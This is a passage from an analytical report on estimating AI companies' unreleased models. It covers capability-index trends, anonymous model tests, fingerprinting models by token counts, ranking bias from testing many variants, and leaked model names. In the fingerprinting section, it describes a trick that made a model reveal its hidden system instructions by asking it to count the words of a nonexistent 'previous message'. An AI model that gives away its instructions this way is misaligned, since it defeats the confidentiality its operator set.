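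According to the study's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies *or governments* to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. The main text gives a lower figure, perhaps because its wording is narrower. The sample leans towards people who already think about self-improving AI. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The participants were predicting whether companies would release a certain kind of model, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many months an ordinary product stays internal.

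Model 2 is the closest case so far to what the majority predicted. Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, or about a month of progress. However, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it can stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't bother with many general skills. That fits the theory that companies keep models internal because they are valuable for research. But if Anthropic has always trained versions it never meant to sell, Model 2 may reflect an old practice that became visible only when the company began publishing risk reports.

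Fable 5 doesn't fit either prediction neatly. Anthropic sold it to everyone, but with classifiers that catch requests about building frontier AI, such as setting up pretraining or designing AI chips. According to the system card, Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. Fable 5 counts as released in the table, but the capabilities most useful to a rival's engineers are still internal.

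Buck also expects the trend towards shorter lags to reverse if a company's models speed up its research so much that it pulls clearly ahead. The company would then feel less pressure to release anything, and its internal models would get further ahead of its products. A lead of 1.5 points would not be enough, although thezvi thinks the figure understates how good Model 2 is.

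## Release dates and capability trends

An analyst can roughly estimate what a company has today from its public releases and an assumed internal lag, which is how much sooner staff have each model than customers do. The analyst plots each released model's index score against its release date, fits a straight line through the points, and shifts the line earlier by the lag. The height of the shifted line at today's date is the estimate.

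### A worked estimate for OpenAI

Between September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and 1 September 2026, ten of its models beat the company's previous best ECI score. Epoch AI scored them as follows:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 |
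| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |

The best-fitting line through these ten scores rises by 14 points a year and reaches 169 on 5 December 2026, which is the expected score for a record-setting OpenAI model released that day. If the internal lag is four months, staff on that date are already using the model that customers will get in early April 2027, when the line reaches about 174. Each extra month of assumed lag adds 1.2 points to the estimate.

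Since progress seems to have sped up, an analyst might prefer to use only the last year of data. The five records from GPT-5 Pro onwards give a much steeper line, at 20 points a year. But four of those five are Pro versions, which use more computation for each answer. Leaving out every Pro version and taking the records among the standard ones gives nine models, ending with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and a slope of just under 13 points a year. The estimates for 5 December are:

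| Assumed internal lag | All ten records | Last year's five records | Standard versions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| 2 months | 171 | 177 | 168 |
| 4 months | 174 | 180 | 171 |
| 6 months | 176 | 184 | 173 |

Increasing the lag from two months to six adds 4 to 7 points to the estimate, depending on the column. The choice of models matters more, changing the estimate by almost 10 points at a four-month lag.

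I would not put much weight on the steep column, and the reason is visible in the data.

The window starts with GPT-5 Pro, which was only 0.3 points better than GPT-5, and excludes GPT-5.6 Sol, which didn't set a record. Among the standard versions, the slope over the last year is 13 points a year, almost the same as over the whole period.

GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, two days after the data ends, so its score can test the three lines. On that date the ten-record line stood at 165, the steep line at 169 and the third at 163. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a score of 166, which favours the ten-record line. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was 169 by late October, which favours the steep line. Claude Fable 5.1 also rose over those weeks, from 164 to 166, so some of Astra's rise probably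 came from the index rather than from anything new about Astra.

### Why the scores move

Epoch AI fits the results of all 41 benchmarks in the ECI together, so a new result for one model can shift the scores of others that nobody has retested. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in Epoch AI's spring comparison of open and closed models but 154.6 in the September data. That two-point difference equals nearly two months of progress, so an analyst should take every score on a plot from the same day's data. Scores from a company's own index don't belong on the plot. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, so Model 2's lead of 1.5 points is on a different scale.

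Some of the benchmark results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, but it can't fully correct for developers who train their models towards well-known benchmarks. If a company does this to the same degree every year, its scores are too high but the slope of its trend is still right, whereas doing it more each year makes the slope too steep.

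Release dates are simpler, but they still require choosing between the date a model's results were published and the date it was released. OpenAI published results for o3 in December 2024 and released the model in April 2025. The trend uses the April date, and using December would place o3 four months earlier. The trend doesn't include Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI fits its trend line to the 13 models that led the industry when they were released. Ten of them are the OpenAI models in the table, so the line is almost the same and also reaches 169 in early December. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the benchmark data and allows for the scatter of models around it. The 90% interval for a new record on 3 December is 165 to 175. Those 10 points equal more than eight months of progress, so even an analyst who knew OpenAI's lag exactly would have a wide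 range of estimates.

### When the trend bends

A straight line also assumes that progress continues at the same rate. Epoch AI tested this on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 by fitting two joined lines to the 17 that had set records. The lines fitted best when they joined at 8 April 2024. The record rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards.

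The speed-up is better established than its date or size. Two straight lines outperform one in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalises the extra complexity. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the new rate runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line model with a smooth exponential curve. If progress follows such a curve, it is still accelerating, and any straight line fitted today will soon underestimate it.

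OpenAI's record shows how badly the method can fail when the trend changes. From March 2023 to August 2024, the company set four records on the index, rising from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 129.1 for a version of GPT-4o. The line through them rises by only 2 points a year, so even with a six-month lag, the method estimates that OpenAI's best internal model at the end of August would have scored 130. On September 12, OpenAI released o1-mini, which scores 136.6. It had been working on the reasoning method behind the o1 models for at least ten months, but its released models' scores did not reflect that work. Because the method only extends the existing trend, it misses an internal model that is unlike its predecessors.

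### The gap between open and closed models

The same data can show how long one group of models takes to catch up with another. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which became the best open-weight model with 151.0 points. The best closed model that day was GPT-5.4 Pro with 158.6, a capability gap of 7.6 points. The time gap runs from the last day when no closed model scored above 151.0 to the release of Kimi K2.6. That day was 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.1, so the gap was five months.

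Epoch AI uses a more lenient rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of resampled datasets. If Kimi K2.6 passes that test against Gemini 3 Pro but not against GPT-5.2 Pro, the gap shrinks to a little over four months. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of four months in time and 8 points in capability (90% interval 7 to 11 points). Its previous analysis, for January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

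The time gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed. The gap also depends on the field. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was about twice as long in cybersecurity.

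Extrapolating the gap is riskier still. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin didn't take the date very seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

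All these figures compare only public models and leave out whatever either side has internally. If Anthropic's staff had Fable 5.1 for two months before its release, and Moonshot's had Kimi K3.1 Pro for one, the gap between what the two companies' employees could use would be a month longer than the public gap. If both companies had their models for the same length of time before release, the two gaps would be equal. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because the leading closed companies don't always release their best models.

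### What the rhythm of releases reveals

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon within seven weeks in autumn 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, described the pace of Google's releases as still accelerating. Such a run may mean that a company has many strong models nearly ready, that it is releasing smaller improvements more often, or that it wants products at more prices.

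The size of each step helps separate these explanations. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Argon's ECI of 166 was 9 points above that of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's smaller line released in early September. On 28 October Google gave selected users Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 9 points above Argon on Artificial Analysis's own index. Training and testing a model usually take longer than the four weeks between Argon's limited release and Carbon's, so Google was probably already working on Carbon when partners first got Argon. If so, Google's staff had a better model when the public got Argon, or soon would. The release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November looks more like a product decision, because Neon was only slightly better than Carbon but cost about 17% less per task.

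The gain in points per month is better evidence of progress than the number of releases. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on a single day in July 2026, with scores of 161, 159 and 156, and none of them beat GPT-5.5 Pro from April.

A long gap between releases is hard to interpret, and the first check is whether it is unusual for that company. The median interval between the ten OpenAI records was 58 days, so two months without a new one was not unusual. The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra was 133 days, longer than any interval in the table. By 1 September, the trend line through the ten records had reached 165, more than 3 points above OpenAI's best public model, even without allowing for a lag. Astra's first score of 166 showed that OpenAI had kept improving its models, and the company had attributed several weeks of the delay to security.

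Similarly, for almost six months after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, none of its new models scored higher, although it kept releasing Flash models. Argon's release in October would have surprised an analyst who had concluded that Google had stalled.

But silence can also mean that a company has little to release. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it by only 0.3 points in February 2024. OpenAI next set a record in April 2024, almost 13 months after GPT-4, with a score 1.4 points above GPT-4's.

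Between a company's releases, an analyst can keep raising the central estimate of its best internal model's score along the trend, but should hold the lower end of the range at the score of the last released model, which the company's staff can still use. The range therefore widens every month until the next release. A report that the company has delayed a release for safety reasons is a reason to stay close to the trend, because such a delay means the company already has an unreleased model.

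## Anonymous tests on public comparison sites

Companies sometimes put their next model on a public comparison site under an invented name, watch how people use it for a week or so, and then announce it. These tests let outsiders see an unreleased model's actual answers, while release dates only let an analyst extrapolate. To estimate how far a company's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones, the analyst still has to work out who made the model and whether that company has a better one.

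Most of the known anonymous tests took place on two sites. Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, has visitors compare two models without seeing their names and turns their votes into a ranking. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests to dozens of models through a single interface, and it offers some of them free under false names.

### From votes to ratings

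A visitor to Arena types a question, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor must pick the better answer or declare a tie before the site shows the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking.

Simply averaging each model's win rate would penalise models that happened to face strong opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who have not all met. It gives each model a rating *R* and assumes that model A beats model B with this probability:

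P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The curve has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, with the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty, and Arena fits the ratings to the votes in the same way. The number 400 is a convention borrowed from chess, under which a model with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. With a 50-point lead, the formula gives a win rate of 1 / (1 + 0.75), or 57%, ignoring ties. It takes about 190 direct comparisons to distinguish that rate from luck at the usual 95% level.

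The differences at the top are smaller than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the rankings for 16 to 22 November by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and GLM 5.3 thirtieth with 1482. In direct comparisons between the two, Carbon would win about 56% of the time.

An Arena rating is also a poor substitute for a capability index. In the same table, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 both have 1503 points, although Fable 5.1 is about 11 points ahead on the ECI, or nine months of progress on the current trend. Visitors vote for the answer they like, and many everyday questions are too easy to distinguish two strong models. Harder tasks distinguish models better. On Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, the first-place model is 186 points ahead of the thirtieth, so it should win about three out of four comparisons between them.

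### What companies gain, and what the rules allow

A developer usually finishes training with several candidate versions and has to choose one to sell. Votes on public comparison sites help it choose, and the developer's reputation doesn't influence the voters because they don't know who made the model.

The developer also gets the conversations, which are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that the same training would win human votes.

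Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026. A company can enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label. Arena tests it until the rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the company withdraws it. Arena then tells the company the result privately and removes the model from the site. Companies may test several variants if the site has capacity. Up to 80% of all comparisons can include an unreleased model.

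Outsiders don't see a codenamed model's rating while the test is running. They can't choose the model either, so they have to keep asking questions until the site happens to serve it. They get only a few sample answers and a codename, such as "summit", which OpenAI used when it tested GPT-5 on the site.

As an exception to this secrecy, Arena will publish a preliminary score before a model's general release if the company lets visitors use the model directly on the site, publicly promises to release it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical. An analyst can then learn from the score how good voters find the model, and from the promise the latest date it should launch. Arena removes the score if the company misses the deadline or releases a different model.

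OpenRouter's tests are more useful to outsiders, because anyone can send the anonymous model an entire benchmark. In return, the company behind the model gets heavy use by working programmers. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) warns users that an anonymous provider may collect what they type and train on it, though each listing has its own terms.

Publicity is another motive, especially for Chinese companies that foreign programmers have heard of but never tried. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, argues that more people will try a free model with a mysterious name than one with an unfamiliar company's logo. Speculation about who owns the model also gives the company free advertising.

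### The main cases

| Anonymous name | First public sighting | Model and owner | Launch or confirmation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot | Late April 2024, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4o, OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | About 2 weeks |
| Pony Alpha | 6 February 2026, OpenRouter | GLM-5, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 11 February 2026 | 5 days |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026, OpenRouter | MiMo-V2-Pro, Xiaomi | 18 March 2026 | 7 days |
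| HappyHorse | April 2026, Artificial Analysis | HappyHorse, Alibaba | April 2026 | A few days |
| Elephant Alpha | 13 April 2026, OpenRouter | Ling-2.6-flash, Ant Group | 21 April 2026 | 8 days |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026, OpenRouter | GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai | 26 August 2026 | 6 days |

The name "gpt2-chatbot" was a joke, since GPT-2 was five years old and the new model was obviously far better. Many visitors took it for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, it confirmed that it had been testing a version on the site under a variation of the name. Outside safety testers had received GPT-4o in early March, so the model existed at least ten weeks before launch, but it was visible on the site for only the last two.

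Pony Alpha processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to *GLM-5*, a blog post on the model's launch. People guessed that it was DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude before the evidence began to point to Zhipu, which had already announced roughly when GLM-5 would come out.

Many people wrongly guessed that Hunter Alpha, a free model released anonymously in March, was V4, the next model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Local media had expected V4 as early as April, and Hunter Alpha's trillion parameters and million-token context window were similar to what reports about V4 had described. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*, adds that the chatbot called itself "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same month as DeepSeek's own chatbot. A week later Xiaomi,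 which makes phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early internal build of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

All that evidence was accurate, but it would have fitted any Chinese developer with a large new model. Anyone who accepted the DeepSeek theory credited DeepSeek with a model it hadn't built and wrongly assumed that Xiaomi had no comparable model. The head of Xiaomi's model team, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek, which may have made the two companies' models harder to tell apart.

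OpenRouter's *Elephant Alpha* (2026) did not name the model's owner but otherwise described it honestly, as a model with 100 billion parameters that used few tokens. Ant Group claimed the model eight days later and published the weights on 29 April. CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-flash, targeting agent workflows* (2026) gives the exact size as 104 billion parameters, of which only 7.4 billion are active at a time.

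HappyHorse, a video generation model, appeared on Artificial Analysis's blind-vote ranking. It took first place from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and pushed Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 down the ranking. After several days of speculation, Alibaba confirmed that one of its teams had built HappyHorse.

Ox Alpha drew the most traffic, processing about 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week, twice as many as its nearest competitor. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reports that Z.ai used the week to test whether a cluster of Chinese-made chips could handle that much demand.

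On OpenRouter, these companies acknowledged their anonymous models within five to eight days, so an anonymous listing there is good evidence of a launch within about a week. A sighting on Arena is much weaker evidence of timing, because companies test many versions there that they never release. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports over 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models.

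Many of the models tested this way are also far from their owners' best. Ling-2.6-flash and GLM-5.3-Flash are cheap, fast models, as is Space Bunny Alpha, which OpenRouter's *Stealth* now identifies as MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. OpenRouter described Crouton Alpha, which appeared on 3 November 2026, as a "lightweight model", and nobody had claimed it by 8 November. A company that is holding back a model because it can break into computers, or because rivals might distil it, would defeat that purpose by offering it free to strangers. Anonymous tests mostly reveal models that their owners are about to sell, so a lack of sightings is not evidence that a company has no better model internally.

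### Working out who made a model

The most reliable clues come from the software that handles a model's text, such as its tokenizer, rather than from the model's answers. A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model reads it, and different developers' tokenizers split the same text differently. One may treat "unreleased" as a single token and another as three. OpenRouter reports how many tokens each request used, so an investigator can send the same text to the anonymous model and to several known ones and compare the counts. One match could be luck, but a long run of matches on varied text almost certainly means that the two models use the same tokenizer.

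Ben Davis, an independent researcher, tested Ox Alpha the day after it appeared. 李 describes the tests in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, a Chinese news report. On each of 25 prompts, Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 more than that of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

A constant surplus suggests that somebody was adding the same hidden text to every request. The marketing firm DEJAN describes finding such a text in *Ox Alpha is GLM*. The firm asked Ox Alpha how many words were in "the previous message". There was no previous user message, so the model counted the words of its hidden instructions, copying them out in its visible reasoning. The instructions told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. They are 56 words long, which with punctuation is about the right length to explain Davis's 75 tokens.

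A tokenizer alone can't identify a model's developer, because another company can adopt a publicly available one or build on a rival's open-weight model. Davis therefore also compared how Ox Alpha and other models handled video. On four test clips, Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens as Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo, about 147 per second of video, regardless of frame rate. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max gave clearly different counts. Ox Alpha also rejected audio input, as Z.ai's model does, while MiMo v2.5 accepts it.

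Error messages can also reveal who made a model. When a user sends too many requests or an invalid setting, the wording and layout of the reply often follow one company's format, which programmers recognize. Some users noticed that Ox Alpha's error messages for invalid reasoning settings closely resembled GLM-5.3's. *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* describes how the makers of the programming tool Roo Code hid a model's origin. They rewrote error messages in a generic format and replaced the identification codes on responses, but considered the tokenizer an identifying trait they couldn't remove. They also recommend checking how the model calls outside tools, and advise companies to expect secrecy to last days or weeks at most.

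Writing habits are weaker evidence because a developer can change them with a little extra training. Davis counted about 1.3 emoji per thousand characters in Ox Alpha's answers, close to the rate for Z.ai's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen. Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. The count narrowed the list of likely developers but couldn't distinguish Z.ai from Alibaba.

DEJAN measured style with a compression program of the kind that makes ZIP files. Such programs save space by storing a repeated phrase only once, so two texts with many phrases in common take up less room together. If *C* is the size of a text after compression, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is:

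distance = (C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two samples compress to 10 and 12 kilobytes separately. If they compress to 20 kilobytes together, the distance between them is (20 − 10) / 12 = 0.83. If they compress to 17, the distance is 0.58, and the models that wrote them are more likely to be related. The samples need to cover the same subjects, or the distance will mostly reflect differences in subject.

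Asking the model who made it is the most obvious method and among the worst. The answer comes from the model's training and instructions, not from direct knowledge of its maker. Training data is full of text by and about other companies' chatbots, so models sometimes wrongly name a competitor. The owner of an anonymous model can also instruct it not to reveal its maker, as Z.ai did. In its replies to Reuters, Hunter Alpha claimed to know only its name, its size and how much text it could hold. Self-identification does sometimes work, and Pony Alpha called itself GLM in reply to some prompts, but such an answer is only a lead to check against token counts.

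In *LLMmap* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese identified 42 known language model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight well-chosen questions. Unreleased models are harder to identify because nobody has a sample of their answers to compare against. At best, a test can match one to an older related model, and the accuracy on known models doesn't apply to unreleased ones.

Davis said he was "99% certain" that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5 family, while others expected a Gemini model because of vague posts by Google employees. He was right about the family, but the report on his tests mistook Ox Alpha for Z.ai's next flagship. It was a Flash model at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. Token counts can identify a model's developer without showing where the model belongs in the developer's range, which matters more for the unseen margin. A name in a catalogue or a piece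 of software sometimes shows this.

### Early scores for an anonymous model

The flagship theory came partly from an early test result. Ox Alpha solved 8 out of 10 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and people compared its 80% with 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 62% for GLM-5.3. But with only ten tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Other users later ran a larger test and got about 63%. A model that solves 63% of such tasks in the long run will solve at least eight out of ten about 22% of the time, so luck alone could explain the first result.

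Lucky scores are also more likely to spread. Dozens of people each try a new anonymous model on a few tasks, and people mostly repeat the most impressive score.

Other scores were too low for reasons unrelated to ability. The researcher Serafim Batzoglou ran Ox Alpha on INDUCTION, a test of abstract reasoning, and it scored below GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. He needed 551 requests to get 87 usable answers, because the rest came back empty or as errors. He couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the model or with the connection through OpenRouter. The difference matters when estimating what Z.ai's engineers have internally, because they don't use the model through OpenRouter, although 极客公园 remarks that customers needn't care, since they want a product that works.

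### The best of 27

A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets an inflated score even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues collected a sample of Arena comparisons between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, just before the company released Llama 4. Google had ten. Meta had 43 when counting Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images.

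To see how much this could help, imagine that all 27 variants have the same true rating. Each measured rating is off by a random amount, because a finite number of people voted, and σ is the typical size (the standard deviation) of that error. Meta picks the highest. For there to be an even chance that all 27 stay below some level, each one must stay below it with probability *p*, where:

p^27 = 0.5, so p = 0.975

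If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, each error has about a 97.5% chance of being below 1.95σ. The chance that all 27 are below it is only about half, so the highest score is more than 1.95σ too high about half the time. Publishing only that score overstates the model's performance by 2.0σ on average.

The excess in rating points depends on the number of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating in November had a margin of ±10 after 4,262 votes, which implies a σ of about 5 if that is the usual 95% margin. After 3,000 votes, σ would be about 6, and the best of 27 would score about 12 points too high. After 1,000 votes, the excess would be about 21 points. Twelve points change the expected win rate by less than 2 percentage points, but they would have raised the tenth model in November's ranking to the level of the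 third.

Singh and colleagues estimate a much larger advantage. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, which can't both follow from the same assumptions. LMArena replied that the simulation behind these figures drew ratings at random with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. In LMArena's own simulation, which *Feedback on Figure 7* describes as starting from real Arena data, the best of 50 identical variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 for the same case, so LMArena's figure is believable.

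Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the site, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that keeps only the higher score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena considers finding the better version to be the purpose of a benchmark, while Singh and colleagues object that companies with few or no entries don't get the same chance to do so.

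Arena's rankings measure popularity with its voters, which is a problem for anyone using them to estimate a hidden model's ability. An experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the version Meta released found that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled answers that had won the votes, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled it experimental, but most readers of the ranking took the score as Llama 4's.

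LMArena promised in 2025 to mark a model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rules apply the mark to every model that was tested anonymously, but they require only "enough" new votes and give no number. LMArena did not adopt the two reforms that would have removed the problem, publishing every private score and capping the number of variants at about three.

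New votes dilute the bias because they played no part in choosing the model. If the best of 27 models starts out 12 points too high on 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the excess to about 6 points, even if the old votes stay in the count, and 27,000 new votes reduce it to about 1. An analyst who waits that long will have a fair rating, but by then the model will have been on sale for weeks.

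## Leaked names, files and settings

Before a launch, a company writes an announcement, builds a web page, sets a price and gives cloud providers time to connect the model to their systems. Any of these steps can leave the model's name where outsiders may find it. Outsiders who find a leaked name usually can't use the model yet, unlike in an anonymous test, where they can use it but aren't told its name.

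These are the main cases from 2026:

| Leaked name | Where it appeared | First seen | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Draft announcement in an open file store | 26 March | Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | 12 days |
| claude-fable-5-5 | A software tool's price file, then a cloud catalogue | 13 October | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 27 days |
| gpt-6.1-terra | A partner's public code | 16 October | System card for GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October | 10 days |
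| Mythos 5.5 | Code of Anthropic's website | 1 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | 8 days |
| gpt-6.2-astra | Usage data from a live service | 1 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 16 days |
| Claude Saga 6 | Screenshot of a ranking | 20 November | Author called the post a spoof | None |

### Documents and web pages

The Mythos draft is the most informative of these leaks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left the draft in a data store that anyone could search. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic's publishing system made every uploaded file public by default, which left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them. Apple made a similar mistake in 2018, when the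 names of new iPhones appeared in a file on its website hours before launch. Days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic also accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

Two security researchers examined the Mythos files for Fortune, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. Those customers therefore had access before the limited release that Anthropic announced on 7 April. The leaked draft revealed the model to outsiders 12 days before the announcement, when staff had been using it for 30 days.

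A genuine draft can show that a model exists, and what the company thinks of it and plans to do with it. This draft described a new tier above Opus, then Anthropic's largest model size. It said training was complete, the model was expensive to run and Anthropic would first offer it to organisations defending their software. Most of this proved right. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* names Apple and NVIDIA among the partners that got access in April.

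The draft was much less useful for measuring the model, because it gave no scores, only the phrase "dramatically higher scores" in a comparison with Opus 4.6. scaling01 later estimated the lead at about 6 points on the ECI, but the same phrase could have described a lead of 3 points or 15. The model's name was also unsettled. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), there were two versions of the draft, one using the name Mythos and the other Capybara, though the subtitle of the Capybara version still used Mythos.

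Website code usually reveals a model's name and little else. On 1 November a technology blogger found "Mythos 5.5" in the code of Anthropic's page about its Mythos models, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026). The name appeared six times, in places such as a hidden heading and image descriptions, while the visible text still described Mythos 5.1. Another user soon reported that Anthropic had removed the name. Companies tend to prepare such pages shortly before a launch, so the find suggested that one was near. Anthropic did launch a model eight days later, but called it Mythos 5.2.

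### Catalogues and partners' code

Firms that resell access to AI models add new ones to their systems early so that they can support them from the first day. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that passes requests to many companies' models and tracks the cost. On 13 October its price file for Microsoft's Azure cloud contained an entry for "claude-fable-5-5". *Anthropic和OpenAI新模型，被曝即将上线* (梦瑶, 2026) reports that the name appeared in an Azure catalogue some days later, marked as generally available. The listing then disappeared, and nobody had established that customers could use the model. On 9 November Microsoft (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on its cloud.

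The LiteLLM entry looked like stronger evidence than a bare name because it listed prices and token limits. Fable 5.5 would cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reusing input it had already processed would cost 25 cents per million tokens. The model would accept up to a million tokens and produce up to 128,000.

All these figures match those of Fable 5.1. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that model's launch on 1 September, along with a 75% cut in the price of rereading. LiteLLM warns that its tool overcounts the cost fortyfold without an entry for that price, so a programmer adding an unreleased model had good reason to copy the old figures as a placeholder. Fable 5.2 went on sale at $8 and $40 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), so an analyst who took the leaked price as Anthropic's plan would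 have overestimated the launch price by 25%.

The number 5.5 is harder to dismiss as a placeholder, because it appeared on Anthropic's own website as well as in Microsoft's catalogue. The leaks fit two explanations. Anthropic may have renamed the model shortly before launch, in which case the leaked model is now public as Fable 5.2. Or it may have a separate Fable 5.5 that it was holding in reserve when it launched Fable 5.2 and still hasn't released, which would mean its unseen margin was larger than the launch suggested.

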